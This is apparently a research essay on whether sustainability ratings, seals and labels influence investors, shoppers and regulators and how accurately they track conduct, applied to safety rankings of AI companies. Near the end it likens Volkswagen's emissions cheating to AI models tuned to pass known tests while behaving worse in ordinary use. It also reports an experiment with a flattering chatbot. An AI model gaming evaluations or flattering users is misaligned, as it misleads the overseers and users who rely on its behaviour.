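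Hawn, Chatterji and Mitchell (2018), in *Do investors actually value sustainability?*, objected that such studies covered short periods and often a single region, and typically didn't compare the firms with similar ones outside the index. They followed the index from 1999 to 2015, across 27 countries, and matched its members to outside firms in the same industry with similar earnings and assets. They found that joining, staying on or leaving the index made little difference to a firm's share price. They also found some signs that investors had come to value firms that stayed on the index, while their reactions to American firms weakened.

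Durand, Paugam and Stolowy (2019), in *Do investors actually value sustainability indices?*, came closer to holding conduct fixed by comparing index members with non-members that another agency had rated about as highly for social responsibility. Again, neither share prices nor trading volumes changed significantly. But more financial analysts followed firms that joined, and long-term investors, such as pension funds, held a larger percentage of the shares in firms that stayed. The Global Network for Advanced Management's *Sustainability Indices* (2020), which draws on an interview with two of the researchers, puts the gain at up to five more analysts in a decade and an average of $150 million in shares passing to long-term investors. Some of this may still reflect differences between the firms, since a firm that applies for a sustainability index may also seek analysts' attention more actively.

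Share prices are a poor way to detect whether an endorsement attracts investors. If a new investor buys from a shareholder who doesn't care about sustainability, the price barely moves. Mutual funds allow a better test because they grow when investors put money in and shrink when investors take it out.

In March 2016 the research firm Morningstar began awarding mutual funds between one and five globes for the sustainability of their holdings. It rated more than 20,000 funds, which together held over $8 trillion. The best 10% in each category of fund got five globes and the worst 10% got one. The underlying information was already public, but it took investors considerable effort to put together. *Do Investors Value Sustainability?* (Hartzmark and Sussman, 2018) compared the money flowing into and out of American funds before and after the launch. In the nine months before, flows were similar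 for the funds that would later get one globe and those that would get five. In the eleven months after, five-globe funds gained about 4% of their size and one-globe funds lost about 6%. Hartzmark and Sussman estimate that the ratings moved $24–32 billion into the best-rated funds and $12–15 billion out of the worst-rated. The ratings had no significant effect on funds with two, three or four globes.

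Comparing funds just above and just below a rating cutoff can separate the effect of the rating from the effect of the conduct it measures. In June 2016, Morningstar ranked 265 funds in one emerging-markets category and gave five globes to the top 26. The 26th and 27th funds must have been almost equally sustainable, and Morningstar printed each fund's percentile rank beside its globes, so anyone could see this. Across all categories, funds just above the five-globe cutoff took in roughly 0.6% of their size more per month than funds just below it, or about $6 million a month for a billion-dollar fund.

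Investors also inferred more from the globes than Morningstar's rating measured. In an experiment, business students and online participants expected funds with more globes to earn higher returns at lower risk, though the real five-globe funds showed no sign of higher returns in their first eleven months. This halo effect appeared even in judgments about money, where people have good reason to be careful. When Hartzmark and Sussman asked 482 people what "sustainability" covers, 79% included the environment, but no other element reached half, although the rating also covers social issues and governance. The word "safety" has at least as wide a range of meanings when people apply it to AI.

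Investors who buy large private stakes in an AI company can question its managers directly, so they should need a published grade less than someone choosing a mutual fund. However, Hartzmark and Sussman found that institutions moved their money in response to Morningstar's globe ratings of funds about as much as other investors did, so expertise does not always keep investors from being swayed by a rating.

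### Shoppers and applicants

The cleanest evidence on customers comes from coffee. *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015) reports an experiment in 26 New England stores of an American grocery chain, using two coffees that were already Fair Trade certified and sold from bins. Each store put a Fair Trade label on the bins for four weeks and a placebo label for another four, in random order. The placebo was the same size and color but showed only the supplier's brand name. The coffee was the same throughout, so any difference in sales came from the label.

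The Fair Trade label raised sales by almost 10%, while sales of a similar French roast without the label fell by about 9%. In the earlier model, an unlisted company loses when readers overrate a list. Something similar may have happened to the unlabeled coffee, whose beans had not changed either.

In a second experiment, the stores raised the price of both labeled coffees by a dollar a pound and asked shoppers to pay the extra dollar in support of Fair Trade. Sales of the French roast, normally $11.99, held steady, though the estimate is imprecise. Past promotions suggested that such an increase would ordinarily cut its sales by about a third. Sales of the cheaper blend, normally $10.99, fell by 30%, roughly what one would expect without any label. In an earlier survey that Hainmueller and colleagues cite, more than half of coffee buyers had said they would pay at least a dollar extra for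 Fair Trade. The shoppers who bought the blend evidently wouldn't, so surveys like the one Vaintrob quoted on animal-welfare claims probably overstate what a label is worth.

AI models differ from one another more than bins of coffee do. A label can determine which of two nearly identical products a buyer chooses, but a business that needs a model to write software will probably care much more about how well the model does that. The business is also unlikely to see a safety grade next to the price.

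Job applicants resemble college applicants, who also make a large decision rarely and can't observe quality well beforehand. Luca and Smith (2013), in *Salience in Quality Disclosure*, studied the college rankings of the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*. When the magazine printed ranks, a college that rose by one place received about one percentage point more applications. When it listed colleges alphabetically, their ranks had no effect on applications. The magazine still published data on quality and explained its method, but students apparently didn't work out the ranks themselves.

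The effect could be smaller for an AI company's safety rank. Students want to attend a highly ranked college partly because employers will recognize the rank. An engineer gets no comparable credential from working for the company that came first in the AI Safety Index, unless future employers also care about safety. But people who use the 80,000 Hours job board care much more about AI risk than the average engineer does, so a safety rank could matter more to them.

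Organizations also choose which ratings and certifications to display. In *Strategic Disclosure*, Luca and Smith (2014) examined the websites of 240 MBA programs and found that mid-ranked schools were the most likely to display their rankings and top schools the least likely. Economists call this countersignaling, because a widely admired school can look more confident by saying nothing. It is another possible reason why Anthropic doesn't appear to promote its first place in the AI Safety Index. Schools that did badly in the *U.S. News* ranking were more likely to display a certification from another publisher, the Princeton Review. Together, these findings suggest that mid-ranked AI companies, and those that did badly in one assessment but can cite another, may be the most likely to use endorsements as advertising.

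### Prosecutors and legislators

The largest benefit in this literature concerns criminal penalties. American law forbids companies to bribe foreign officials, and nearly all cases end in a settlement that the company negotiates with prosecutors. Official guidelines base the sanction largely on the revenue the bribes brought in. *Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong, Kubik and colleagues, 2019) compares the sanctions in 131 cases from 1989 to 2016 with the companies' ESG ratings. The rating adds up a company's strengths and subtracts its concerns on about 60 indicators, including charitable giving and employee relations.

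One extra point was associated with a sanction about 30% lower for the same revenue from bribes. That is $6.6 million off the average sanction of $22 million, but a few very large cases pull that average up. The median sanction was $6.6 million, so a typical company would have saved about $2 million.

Highly rated companies may have paid less serious bribes in ways the case files don't record. To address this, Hong and colleagues used the length of the legal code in each company's headquarters state, adjusted for the state's population. Companies in states with longer codes tend to have higher ratings, but a state's code should have little to do with how a foreign subsidiary pays bribes. If the code affects sanctions only through companies' reputations, comparing companies by their states' codes removes the bias. By this estimate, an extra rating point lowers the sanction by 65%, or $14.3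 million on average.

The direction of the effect is more credible than the 65% estimate of its size. Companies in states with long legal codes may also have more experienced lawyers, who could negotiate better settlements whatever the company's reputation. Hong and colleagues also had no revenue figure for 48 of the cases and estimated it from the size of the bribes. An earlier version of the research, *Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong and Liskovich, 2015), reported a much smaller saving of $2 million. A halo effect would explain the better settlements well, either because prosecutors give a respected company the benefit of the doubt or because they expect a jury to do so and settle for less.

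This is evidence about reputation in general, since Hong and colleagues treat the rating as a rough measure of a company's reputation and nothing suggests that prosecutors looked it up. The closest parallel in AI would be the state attorneys general's suits against OpenAI, if they end in negotiation. But those suits are about safety itself, whereas the bribery study asked whether a good record on the environment or charity helped a company accused of something unrelated. An attorney general who alleges that a company lied about safety would have good reason to distrust its reputation for safety.

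Legislators seem to respond to published rankings too, though not necessarily by rewarding the winners. The NBER's *Ranking Affects the Financial Resources of Public Colleges* (2007) summarizes research by Ginger Zhe Jin and Alex Whalley, who found that exposure in the *U.S. News* rankings led state governments to give public colleges more money per student. The response was stronger in states where more citizens were politically active, cared about higher education and bought the magazine from newsstands, which suggests that the pressure came through voters. A legislature might give a college more money out of either pride or embarrassment at its ranking. The difference would matter to an AI company, because pride in a safe domestic industry might lead to lighter regulation, while embarrassment at a table of Ds and Fs might lead to stricter laws.

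### Races between early car makers

In the 1890s, many people saw the car as dangerous and as a toy for the rich. The first races were mainly reliability trials, and manufacturers soon used them to sell cars to a mass market. Maryland Smith Research's *Replication Study Spotlights Seminal 'Social Construction of Reputation' Findings* (2018) quotes Henry Ford's recollection that "Winning a race or making a record was then the best kind of advertising."

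Rao (1994), in *The Social Construction of Reputation*, used these races to study how contests create favorable reputations. Rao found that American car makers between 1895 and 1912 were less likely to fail the more contests they had won. Goldfarb, Zavyalova and Pillai (2018), in *Did victories in certification contests affect the survival of organizations*, repeated the analysis with additional controls and got the same result.

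According to Rice Business, the business school of Rice University, they also found that firms that took part in races survived longer, whether or not they won. This is awkward for the theory. Audiences may have admired any firm willing to test its cars in public. But firms with good cars and competent managers were probably more likely both to enter races and to survive, so the races may not have helped at all. In terms of the earlier formula, *c* and *e* moved together, and no experiment can now separate them.

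The same ambiguity applies to the five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. If they prosper, it could be because people respect companies that submit to scrutiny, or because well-run companies tend to answer surveys. The analogy with car racing also makes AI endorsements look more informative than they are, because a car that finished a long race had shown it could run that far, while a place on a job board shows much less about an AI company.

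### Why some marks matter more than others

The table sets out what each audience could already have known, and how well the comparison separates the mark from the conduct behind it.

| Mark | Was the information available elsewhere? | What changed | Is the mark separated from conduct? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Place on the Dow Jones index | Largely, from other ratings | Analysts and owners, but not the share price | Partly, by matching firms on another rating |
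| Morningstar globes | Yes, with effort | Money invested | Yes, at the cutoffs |
| Fair Trade label | Hardly, at the bin | Sales | Yes, same coffee |
| *U.S. News* rank | Yes, even in the alphabetical lists | Applications | Largely, since the effect vanished when the magazine hid the ranks |
| ESG rating in bribery cases | Yes | Sanctions | No |
| Victory in a car race | Partly, from driving the car | Survival | No |

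The best-supported finding is that ratings and labels have more influence when they are easy to see. Students ignored a ranking that they would have had to work out, and investors followed the globes while largely ignoring the more precise percentile printed in smaller text beside them. In the coffee experiment, the French roast bins already had a half-inch Fair Trade logo, which Hainmueller and colleagues describe as almost invisible to a casual shopper. Sales rose when they replaced it with a two-inch label. On this evidence, an AI company's overall rank will influence people more than its six domain grades will.

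The globes are strong evidence that a mark can matter without telling people anything new, since Morningstar only repackaged public data and still moved billions of dollars. An endorser of AI companies could therefore affect how they fare without discovering anything about them, as long as its selection is easier to read than the underlying documents.

How much the audience already knows should matter as well, and the earlier model shows how. Take readers who believe in that model's stricter rule (90% of careful companies listed, 10% of careless ones). Someone who starts with a belief *p* that a company is careful will, on seeing it listed, move to

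9*p* / (1 + 8*p*).

A reader who starts at 0.25 moves to 0.75, a gain of 0.50, the largest possible under this rule. A reader who starts at 0.95 gains only 0.04. A reader who starts at 0.02, nearly certain that the company is reckless, gains about 0.14. So a listing should help a company most when people know little about it or mildly distrust it, and least when its reputation is already settled.

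The evidence for this is weaker than the arithmetic suggests. Among the roughly 2% of funds in the Morningstar data that had always advertised themselves as sustainable, the globes made no significant difference. Investors in those funds had presumably made up their minds already, but there were too few funds to be sure. Rao's theory implied that victories in car races should matter most when buyers were most uncertain, but neither Rao nor Goldfarb and colleagues found this.

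### Labels on AI products

Experiments on AI labels mostly ask people to imagine a system, show some of them a seal, and measure how much they trust the system. In *In seal we trust?*, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust, except that participants who trusted the issuing institution trusted the AI system more. Participants said they most wanted seals showing that someone had formally verified the system, although they understood this kind least.

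Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has some property for every possible input, which testing can't do. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) tested whether people respond to such a proof. They asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an online bank with one of four advisers: an automated one with no assurance, an automated one that a reliable agency had certified as unbiased, an automated one proven to take account of their preferences, or a certified human.

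The kind of assurance made almost no difference to trust. The median participant invested more with the verified adviser, €65,000 against €50,000, but Tausch and colleagues report this as a pattern in their sample, not an established effect. Learning afterwards whether the investment had succeeded changed participants' trust much more than any certificate had. The money was imaginary, so participants may have had little reason to think hard about the certificate. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that users will reward AI companies for stronger proof of safety.

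*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes the findings as mixed and cites other research in which labels increased trust in AI. One proposed explanation is a "trust tipping point", where labels raise trust most for systems that people find moderately trustworthy and less for those at either extreme. The formula above gives much the same pattern, so the experiments could have conflicting results without any of them being wrong.

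The word "trustworthy" alone can produce a small halo effect. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for car AI that used either "trustworthy" or "reliable". People who read the "trustworthy" version judged specific driving scenarios no differently, but they thought the technology was more benevolent and would be easier to use, though the word doesn't imply ease of use.

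People may pay for a label that protects them personally. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label guaranteeing that a personalized AI service would not leak their data. The average bid was close to the economically optimal amount, and people who used the personalized service were willing to pay more than that. But the guarantee was perfect, which real labels seldom are, and it covered a loss that the buyer would otherwise bear. A customer who picks a company for its care about catastrophic risks gets hardly any extra protection, because a catastrophe would affect other companies' customers too. Like a coffee drinker who pays more to help a farmer, that customer would be paying mainly for other people's benefit.

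Bad marks also seem to change opinions more than behavior. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that flattered them. A label disclosing the flattery slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot's morals (by 0.18 of a standard deviation) and their intention to use it again (by 0.15), but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them. A label disclosing only that they were talking to an AI had no detectable effect on their opinions. If a specific warning on the product itself has such small effects, an F in a report that most users will never open probably drives few of them away.

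The disputed endorsements could have a stronger effect than the seals in these experiments. Participants mostly saw seals from bodies they had no history with, whereas people who use the 80,000 Hours job board chose to go there, presumably because they trust its judgement. Wischnewski and colleagues did find an effect when participants trusted the certifier. The comparison is imperfect, because people who trust a certifier may be more trusting in general, and because the seals concerned an AI system rather than the company behind it.

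### Evidence about AI companies themselves

No published study appears to isolate what an AI company gains from a particular safety endorsement, whether in recruits, customers or political goodwill. Even the effect of a general reputation for safety is hard to establish. Anthropic advertises its safety to business customers, so it presumably expects the claim to help sales, and many of its fellows stay on as employees. But Anthropic also sells some of the most capable models, and a customer or recruit could choose it for that reason alone. The fellows had already spent months working with the company's staff, so they had little need of a ranking to judge what it was like.

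The political value of a safety reputation is even less certain. Reporters reacted to Amodei's call for slower development with some suspicion, as Legum's article shows. A company known for talking about safety may therefore attract more scrutiny as well as more goodwill.

The methods that worked elsewhere are difficult to apply to AI companies. Anthropic and xAI each fell just short of a higher grade in the latest AI Safety Index. Hartzmark and Sussman used near-misses of this kind, but they had thousands of funds to compare, and the index has only nine companies. Changes to the job board don't provide a clean test either. 80,000 Hours narrowed its OpenAI listings in 2024 in response to resignations and exit agreements that would have put off many applicants anyway. Any fall in applications that summer could have come from the news, the listings or both.

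The board could run a better test by listing a random half of the safety vacancies that pass its review a week later than the rest. It would then ask employers how many applications each vacancy received during that week. This would estimate *Y*(*c*, 1) − *Y*(*c*, 0) for applications, because chance alone would decide which vacancies were listed first. As an invented example, if vacancies received 200 applications on average, with a standard deviation of 100, and a listing added 20, the board would need about 390 vacancies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. It could probably collect that many across all its employers. Frontier AI companies supply far fewer, so a result for them alone would take much longer, unless a listing has a much larger effect on their applications.

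## How well ratings and labels track what firms do

A rating can move billions of dollars even if it is inaccurate. In the earlier model, how well we should think of an endorsed company depends on the share of careful companies that receive the endorsement (*a*) and the share of careless companies that do (*b*). Nobody has estimated those shares for frontier AI companies. But researchers have compared ESG ratings with one another and with pollution records, and have checked whether websites with a privacy seal treat visitors better than those without one.

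### How far ESG raters agree

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the scores that six rating agencies gave the same 924 firms in 2014. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean that two agencies' scores rose and fell in perfect step. Credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to default, correlate at 0.99.

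To see what 0.54 means in practice, pick two firms at random and ask two agencies which is better. If scores follow a bell curve and the agencies' correlation is *ρ*, they will put the firms in opposite orders with probability

½ − arcsin(*ρ*)/*π*.

At 0.54 they disagree about 32% of the time, and at 0.99 less than 5% of the time.

Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water use and labor practices, and estimated how much weight each agency gave each category. This let them divide the disagreement into differences in what the agencies cover (scope), how they judge each category (measurement) and how much each category counts (weight).

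An invented example shows how each one works. Suppose agency A gives a company 8 out of 10 for labor practices and 4 for pollution, and averages them to get 6. In each row of the table, agency B differs from agency A in one way.

| How agency B differs from A | B's score | Share of the real disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope: B also covers lobbying, and gives the company 0 for it | (8 + 4 + 0)/3 = 4 | 38% |
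| Measurement: B judges labor practices by court cases instead of staff turnover, and gives 4 | (4 + 4)/2 = 4 | 56% |
| Weight: B counts pollution three times as heavily as labor practices | (8 + 3 × 4)/4 = 5 | 6% |

Under another statistical method, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weights still mattered little. This fits the earlier calculation for the AI Safety Index, in which the top three companies stayed in the same order when existential safety counted for half of the total. If ESG ratings are a guide, the index's weights matter less than whether its reviewers can find out what the companies do.

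Disagreement over measurement is also the hardest kind to excuse. Investors can reasonably differ over whether a rating should include lobbying, but the agencies didn't even agree on matters of public record. Their scores for whether a firm had separate people as chair and chief executive had a correlation of only 0.59. Two agencies' scores for lobbying were negatively correlated, so a firm that scored well with one tended to score badly with the other.

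Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect within agencies. An agency that gave a firm a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in the others, and this accounted for about 15% of the variation in category scores. This may be because agencies assign analysts to firms, so an analyst's general impression of a firm affects every score. At the Future of Life Institute, each reviewer instead grades all the companies in the domains they know best. That should reduce the halo effect, though an AI expert probably has an opinion of Anthropic or xAI before reading the evidence.

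Another possible cause is how raters treat unanswered questions in their questionnaires. Berg and colleagues learned from S&P Global, a rating agency, that some raters won't give a firm a good score on an indicator if the firm leaves the corresponding question blank, however well it performs. This is harsher than the institute's practice of giving AI companies credit for answering its survey.

Even if the ratings agreed closely, they could still be inaccurate, because agencies that read the same company reports can make the same mistakes. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) opposed standardizing the ratings because that would lock in an imperfect measure that firms could learn to manipulate. They argued that the scores contain some signal despite the noise, especially in how they relate to share returns. But share returns are poor evidence of how a firm behaves, so a better test is to compare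 its rating with its record.

### Ratings compared with pollution records

In *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (2007), Chatterji, Levine and Toffel compared KLD's environmental ratings of 588 American companies between 1991 and 2003 with government data on toxic emissions, penalties and spills. At the time, academics relied on KLD more than on any other ratings agency. KLD gave each company up to seven environmental "strengths", such as a strong pollution-prevention program, and up to seven "concerns", such as recent fines.

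Companies with more concerns tended to have worse records later. The table shows how much worse the record tended to be for each extra concern, compared with companies of similar size in the same industry. The last column also adjusts for the company's own earlier record.

| Later outcome | Increase per extra concern | Increase after allowing for the past record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic emissions | Nearly threefold | 33% |
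| Value of penalties | 69% | 50% |
| Chance of a major spill | 19% | 15% |

The total number of strengths predicted none of these outcomes. Even companies with a strength for pollution prevention didn't have significantly lower emissions or penalties. Many strengths may reward benefits that pollution data can't capture, such as a useful green product, but that doesn't explain the result for pollution prevention.

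KLD also missed many of the worst polluters. Of the 32 companies in the top 3% for emissions relative to sales, it had marked only 53% as having substantial emissions. It did better with the companies with the largest total emissions, marking 81%, probably because big polluters are more conspicuous.

Someone who looked up a company's past emissions learned little more from KLD's rating. Past emissions, size and industry together explained 83.1% of the variation in emissions, and adding all 14 of KLD's marks raised this to 83.2%. Without past emissions, the marks, size and industry explained 74.5%. The rating could still help most investors, who never look up the data, but KLD had access to the same records and made poor use of them. Lattanzio and Litov (2019), in *New Stories From Old Data?*, later used KLD's data to predict pollution more accurately by comparing each company with its "green"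 and "toxic" peers.

Concerns mostly recorded what a company had done, while many strengths depended on KLD's judgment of its management. KLD was bad at predicting conduct, so readers of an AI report card should probably treat the two kinds of evidence differently too. When reviewers mark Meta down for enforcing an agreement that silenced a former employee, they are recording something it did, whereas credit for a well-written safety framework is a prediction of what a company will do.

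### Volkswagen in September 2015

The best-known embarrassment for sustainability ratings is Volkswagen's inclusion in the Dow Jones sustainability index in 2014. The company wrote in that year's annual report that top sustainability scores made it more attractive as an employer.

On 10 September 2015, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2015) announced the results of its annual review, which named Volkswagen the leader of the car industry. Volkswagen celebrated the day after the announcement with a press release titled *Volkswagen Is World's Most Sustainable Automotive Group* (3BL Media, 2015). The results were to take effect on 21 September.

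On 18 September, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that cheated on emissions tests. The Irish Times' *Volkswagen stock to be removed from Dow Jones Sustainability indices* dates the company's admission to the same day. The new version of the index took effect three days later with Volkswagen still in it. The index's operators announced Volkswagen's removal on 29 September, effective 6 October. According to Mondo Visione's *Volkswagen AG To Be Removed From The Dow Jones Sustainability Indices* (2015), any potential problem at a member company automatically triggers an analysis of how far the company was involved and how it is responding, and a committee then reviews the case.

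Rating agencies made the same mistake as the index. Volkswagen's *Sustainability ratings* names seven, including MSCI and Sustainalytics, that downgraded the company significantly after the scandal became public. Although the agencies disagreed about much else, they had all missed the fraud, so an investor who checked several of them would have been no safer.

A single scandal can't show how often ratings are wrong, and people remember this one because the error was so large. Volkswagen had also fooled the regulators who tested its cars, so an analyst reading its questionnaire had little chance of catching the deception, which is a good reason to be wary of questionnaires. Reuters Events questioned the validity of the index that autumn because it depended on companies' own declarations. A company can also write a code of conduct much faster than it can cut the energy its factories use. *Results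 Announced for 2015 Dow Jones Sustainability Indices Review* (2015), the announcement by index operator S&P Dow Jones Indices, reports that the world's largest companies did best on codes of conduct and compliance and worst on operational eco-efficiency.

### Worse firms applying for a label

Firms usually have to apply for certification labels, which makes the labels prone to adverse selection, a problem most ratings avoid. A careless firm may want a label more than a careful one does, because it has more to hide. As a result, firms with the label can be less careful on average than firms without it.

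TRUSTe sold seals to websites that met its standards for handling personal data, and companies including eBay and Microsoft displayed them. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with the seal deserved more trust, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that had Edelman on its advisory board. SiteAdvisor's software gave each website a different email address and counted the junk mail that address received. It also installed programs offered by the sites on virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

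| | Trustworthy sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With TRUSTe's seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

A site with the seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as one without it. Sites with the seal still did significantly worse when Edelman compared only sites that collect email addresses or offer downloads. Such sites have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests and might also be more likely to want a seal, which could otherwise have explained the difference.

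The seal appeared on 0.17% of trustworthy sites (*a* in the earlier model) and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones (*b*). A visitor who knew this would be 97.5% confident that a site was trustworthy before seeing the seal and 94.6% confident afterward. Any increase in trust from the seal was therefore unearned legitimacy.

TRUSTe (2006) disagreed with the study. It replied that its process was rigorous, that about 12% of applicants failed and that every successful site had to make changes first. All of this can be true without rescuing the seal, because *b*/*a* has two parts:

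*b*/*a* = (relative chance of applying) × (relative chance of passing),

where each term compares untrustworthy sites with trustworthy ones. TRUSTe's ratio was about 2.2. Suppose its reviewers were good enough to pass untrustworthy applicants only half as often as trustworthy ones. The ratio would still come out at 2.2 if untrustworthy sites were about four and a half times as likely to apply.

TRUSTe and Edelman also measured different things. TRUSTe's standards mainly concerned privacy policies, so a site could meet them and still send its users hundreds of emails a week. Edelman argued that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good business practice, so he judged the seal by what visitors cared about. Readers of a job board can make the same mistake if they take a good vacancy as evidence of a good employer.

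The seal also seems to have become less reliable as it became better known. About 1.8% of TRUSTe's members were untrustworthy in January 2000, compared with 3.4% in January 2006, although Edelman had to assume that sites hadn't changed their behavior between those dates. Edelman suggests that TRUSTe's early members were reputable and that the public was slow to notice when less reputable sites joined, which would have let those sites benefit from the early members' reputation.

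A rival seal from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau network, looked better, with only 3 of its 287 members in the data untrustworthy. An applicant had to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, so the bureau already knew something about it. But the difference from other sites was not statistically significant, and among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate for the seal was negative, though also not significant. Checking applicants properly was also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates, and it later closed the scheme to new applicants.

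TRUSTe had little success policing its members after they joined. None of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require a change at a member site. In November 2014 it agreed to settle US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had promised to recertify every site each year but had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000, or less than $200 for each alleged lapse. The FTC's order, made final in March 2015, also prohibited TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process.

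### Membership without penalties

The American chemical industry set up its Responsible Care program in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so each had a reason to want the others to behave. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that this also tempts companies to free-ride, enjoying the industry's better reputation while leaving the work to others.

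Every member of the industry's main trade association had to adopt the program, which included more than 100 management practices. It required companies to keep reducing waste, for example, but didn't specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association an annual report signed by its chief executive, with no outside check required. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but never expelled one for falling short of the program.

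King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed about 1,500 companies and their 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. Since a large plant naturally emits more than a small one, they then compared each plant's emissions with the amount they would expect,

excess = *E* − (*α* + *β*₁*s* + *β*₂*s*²),

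where *E* is the plant's weighted emissions and *s* its size. They estimated *α*, *β*₁ and *β*₂ separately for each branch of the industry in each year. A positive result meant that the plant was dirtier than others of its size and type.

Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. This may reflect adverse selection, though King and Lenox point out that the dirtiest companies also had the most to learn from the program. If that was why they joined, members should have improved faster than other companies, but King and Lenox found no evidence that they did. They suggest that membership could act as a smoke screen, making companies look alike to outsiders who might otherwise have identified and pressured the worst ones.

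### Certificates for a system on paper

ISO 14001 is an international standard for managing a firm's effect on the environment. To be certified, a plant needs an environmental policy, targets, people responsible for meeting them and a way of checking progress, and an outside auditor normally inspects all this. This makes the standard stricter than Responsible Care. But the firm chooses its own targets and the standard sets no limit on pollution, so a plant can pass with high emissions.

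That leaves room for decoupling, in which a firm adopts a policy or certificate on paper and carries on as before. Staff can prepare the documents for an audit and then go back to their old habits. An auditor who visits for a few days may find it difficult to tell whether staff normally follow the documented system.

A company whose certificates don't reflect its practices could also look better in ratings that count those certificates. Chatterji and colleagues describe a group of rating firms, including KLD, that sold company profiles counting the percentage of a company's plants with an ISO 14001 certificate.

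*Measuring corporate environmental performance* (2010) examined 15 chemical companies and found that those with the most advanced reporting and environmental management tended to release more toxic chemicals and comply less well with the law. Fifteen companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and the pollution may have led to the reporting, since heavy polluters face the most pressure to produce policies and reports. Even if the reports were sincere, an investor who chose companies by the quality of their reports would have tended to pick the heavier polluters.

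### Inspection in the nuclear industry

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up to oversee one another's plants. The institute assesses the plants itself and is backed by a government regulator with the power to close them. According to King and Lenox, the institute twice gave its assessment to the regulator, which followed up and in one case ordered a shutdown.

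A shutdown is an unmistakable change in conduct. TRUSTe and Responsible Care could not have produced one because they had no inspectors who routinely looked for problems and no one with the power to act on what inspectors found. But one shutdown is much weaker evidence than a measured improvement across the industry. The government could also have inspected the plant on its own, so the institute may deserve credit only for drawing attention to it sooner.

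The nuclear industry is a better match for frontier AI than websites are, because it has few companies and its worst accidents are rare and catastrophic. The closest arrangement in AI is probably METR's access to Anthropic, but METR can't order the company to stop anything.

### Which failures carry over to AI companies

Adverse selection can occur only when companies choose whether to take part. It can't affect an uninvited ranking like the Future of Life Institute's, because the institute picks the companies. The relative chance of applying is then 1, and only the accuracy of the grading matters. Companies could choose whether to answer the institute's survey, but the better-graded ones were more likely to answer, the opposite of what happened with TRUSTe.

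Decoupling is a risk for nearly every kind of endorsement.

| Endorsement or pledge | Can careless companies choose to join? | Can a company meet the standard on paper? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job board | No, staff choose the vacancies | Yes, by calling ordinary jobs safety work |
| AI Safety Index | No, except for the survey | Partly, by publishing policies it doesn't follow |
| Fellowship with outside mentors | Possibly, because mentors apply | Less easily, because someone has to do the mentoring |
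| Pledges at AI summits | Yes | Yes, by signing and doing nothing more |

The summit pledges are the closest parallel to Responsible Care. Z.ai and Mistral have not published the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul, and they have apparently faced little more than criticism for it. The chemical industry's association had a partial excuse for its leniency, because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another. Independent job boards and ranking bodies don't face that limit when they drop a company or give it a failing grade.

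Ratings of AI companies also rely on company documents, and this may be a bigger problem in AI than in other industries. Chatterji and colleagues could check KLD's ratings because the law required factories to report the toxic emissions of each plant. No comparable public record exists of how often a frontier AI company overruled its safety staff or skipped a test before a release.

On the other hand, outsiders can test AI models directly, much as SiteAdvisor tested websites, and Gray Swan's tracker already does this. But test results can mislead. Volkswagen's software recognized when a car was being tested and cut emissions only then. Even without cheating by the company, an AI model tuned to do well on known tests may behave worse in ordinary use.

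The small number of companies makes it hard to check a score statistically. With nine companies, a correlation has to be above about 0.67 before statisticians would normally rule out chance. The average correlation between ESG raters is 0.54, which is enough to rule out chance across 924 firms but would not be across nine. Two AI rankings could therefore agree as well as typical ESG ratings do without anyone being confident that the agreement was real. But with so few companies, reviewers can spend far longer on each than an agency that rates thousands.

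The hardest problem is that the worst harms haven't happened. King and Lenox measured routine emissions and left out accidents because they are too rare to reveal much about a firm. If each of the nine AI companies had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, there would still be about a 6% chance that three years would pass without one (0.9²⁷ ≈ 0.058). Three years without a catastrophe therefore can't rule out even that level of risk, let alone show which company is the most careful.

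Researchers could instead check whether a company's grade in one edition of the index predicts smaller failures, such as broken commitments or late incident reports, before the next edition. They would need many editions to get a clear answer, and would have to assume that companies that fail in small ways are more likely to fail in large ones.

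## Whether being rated makes companies behave better

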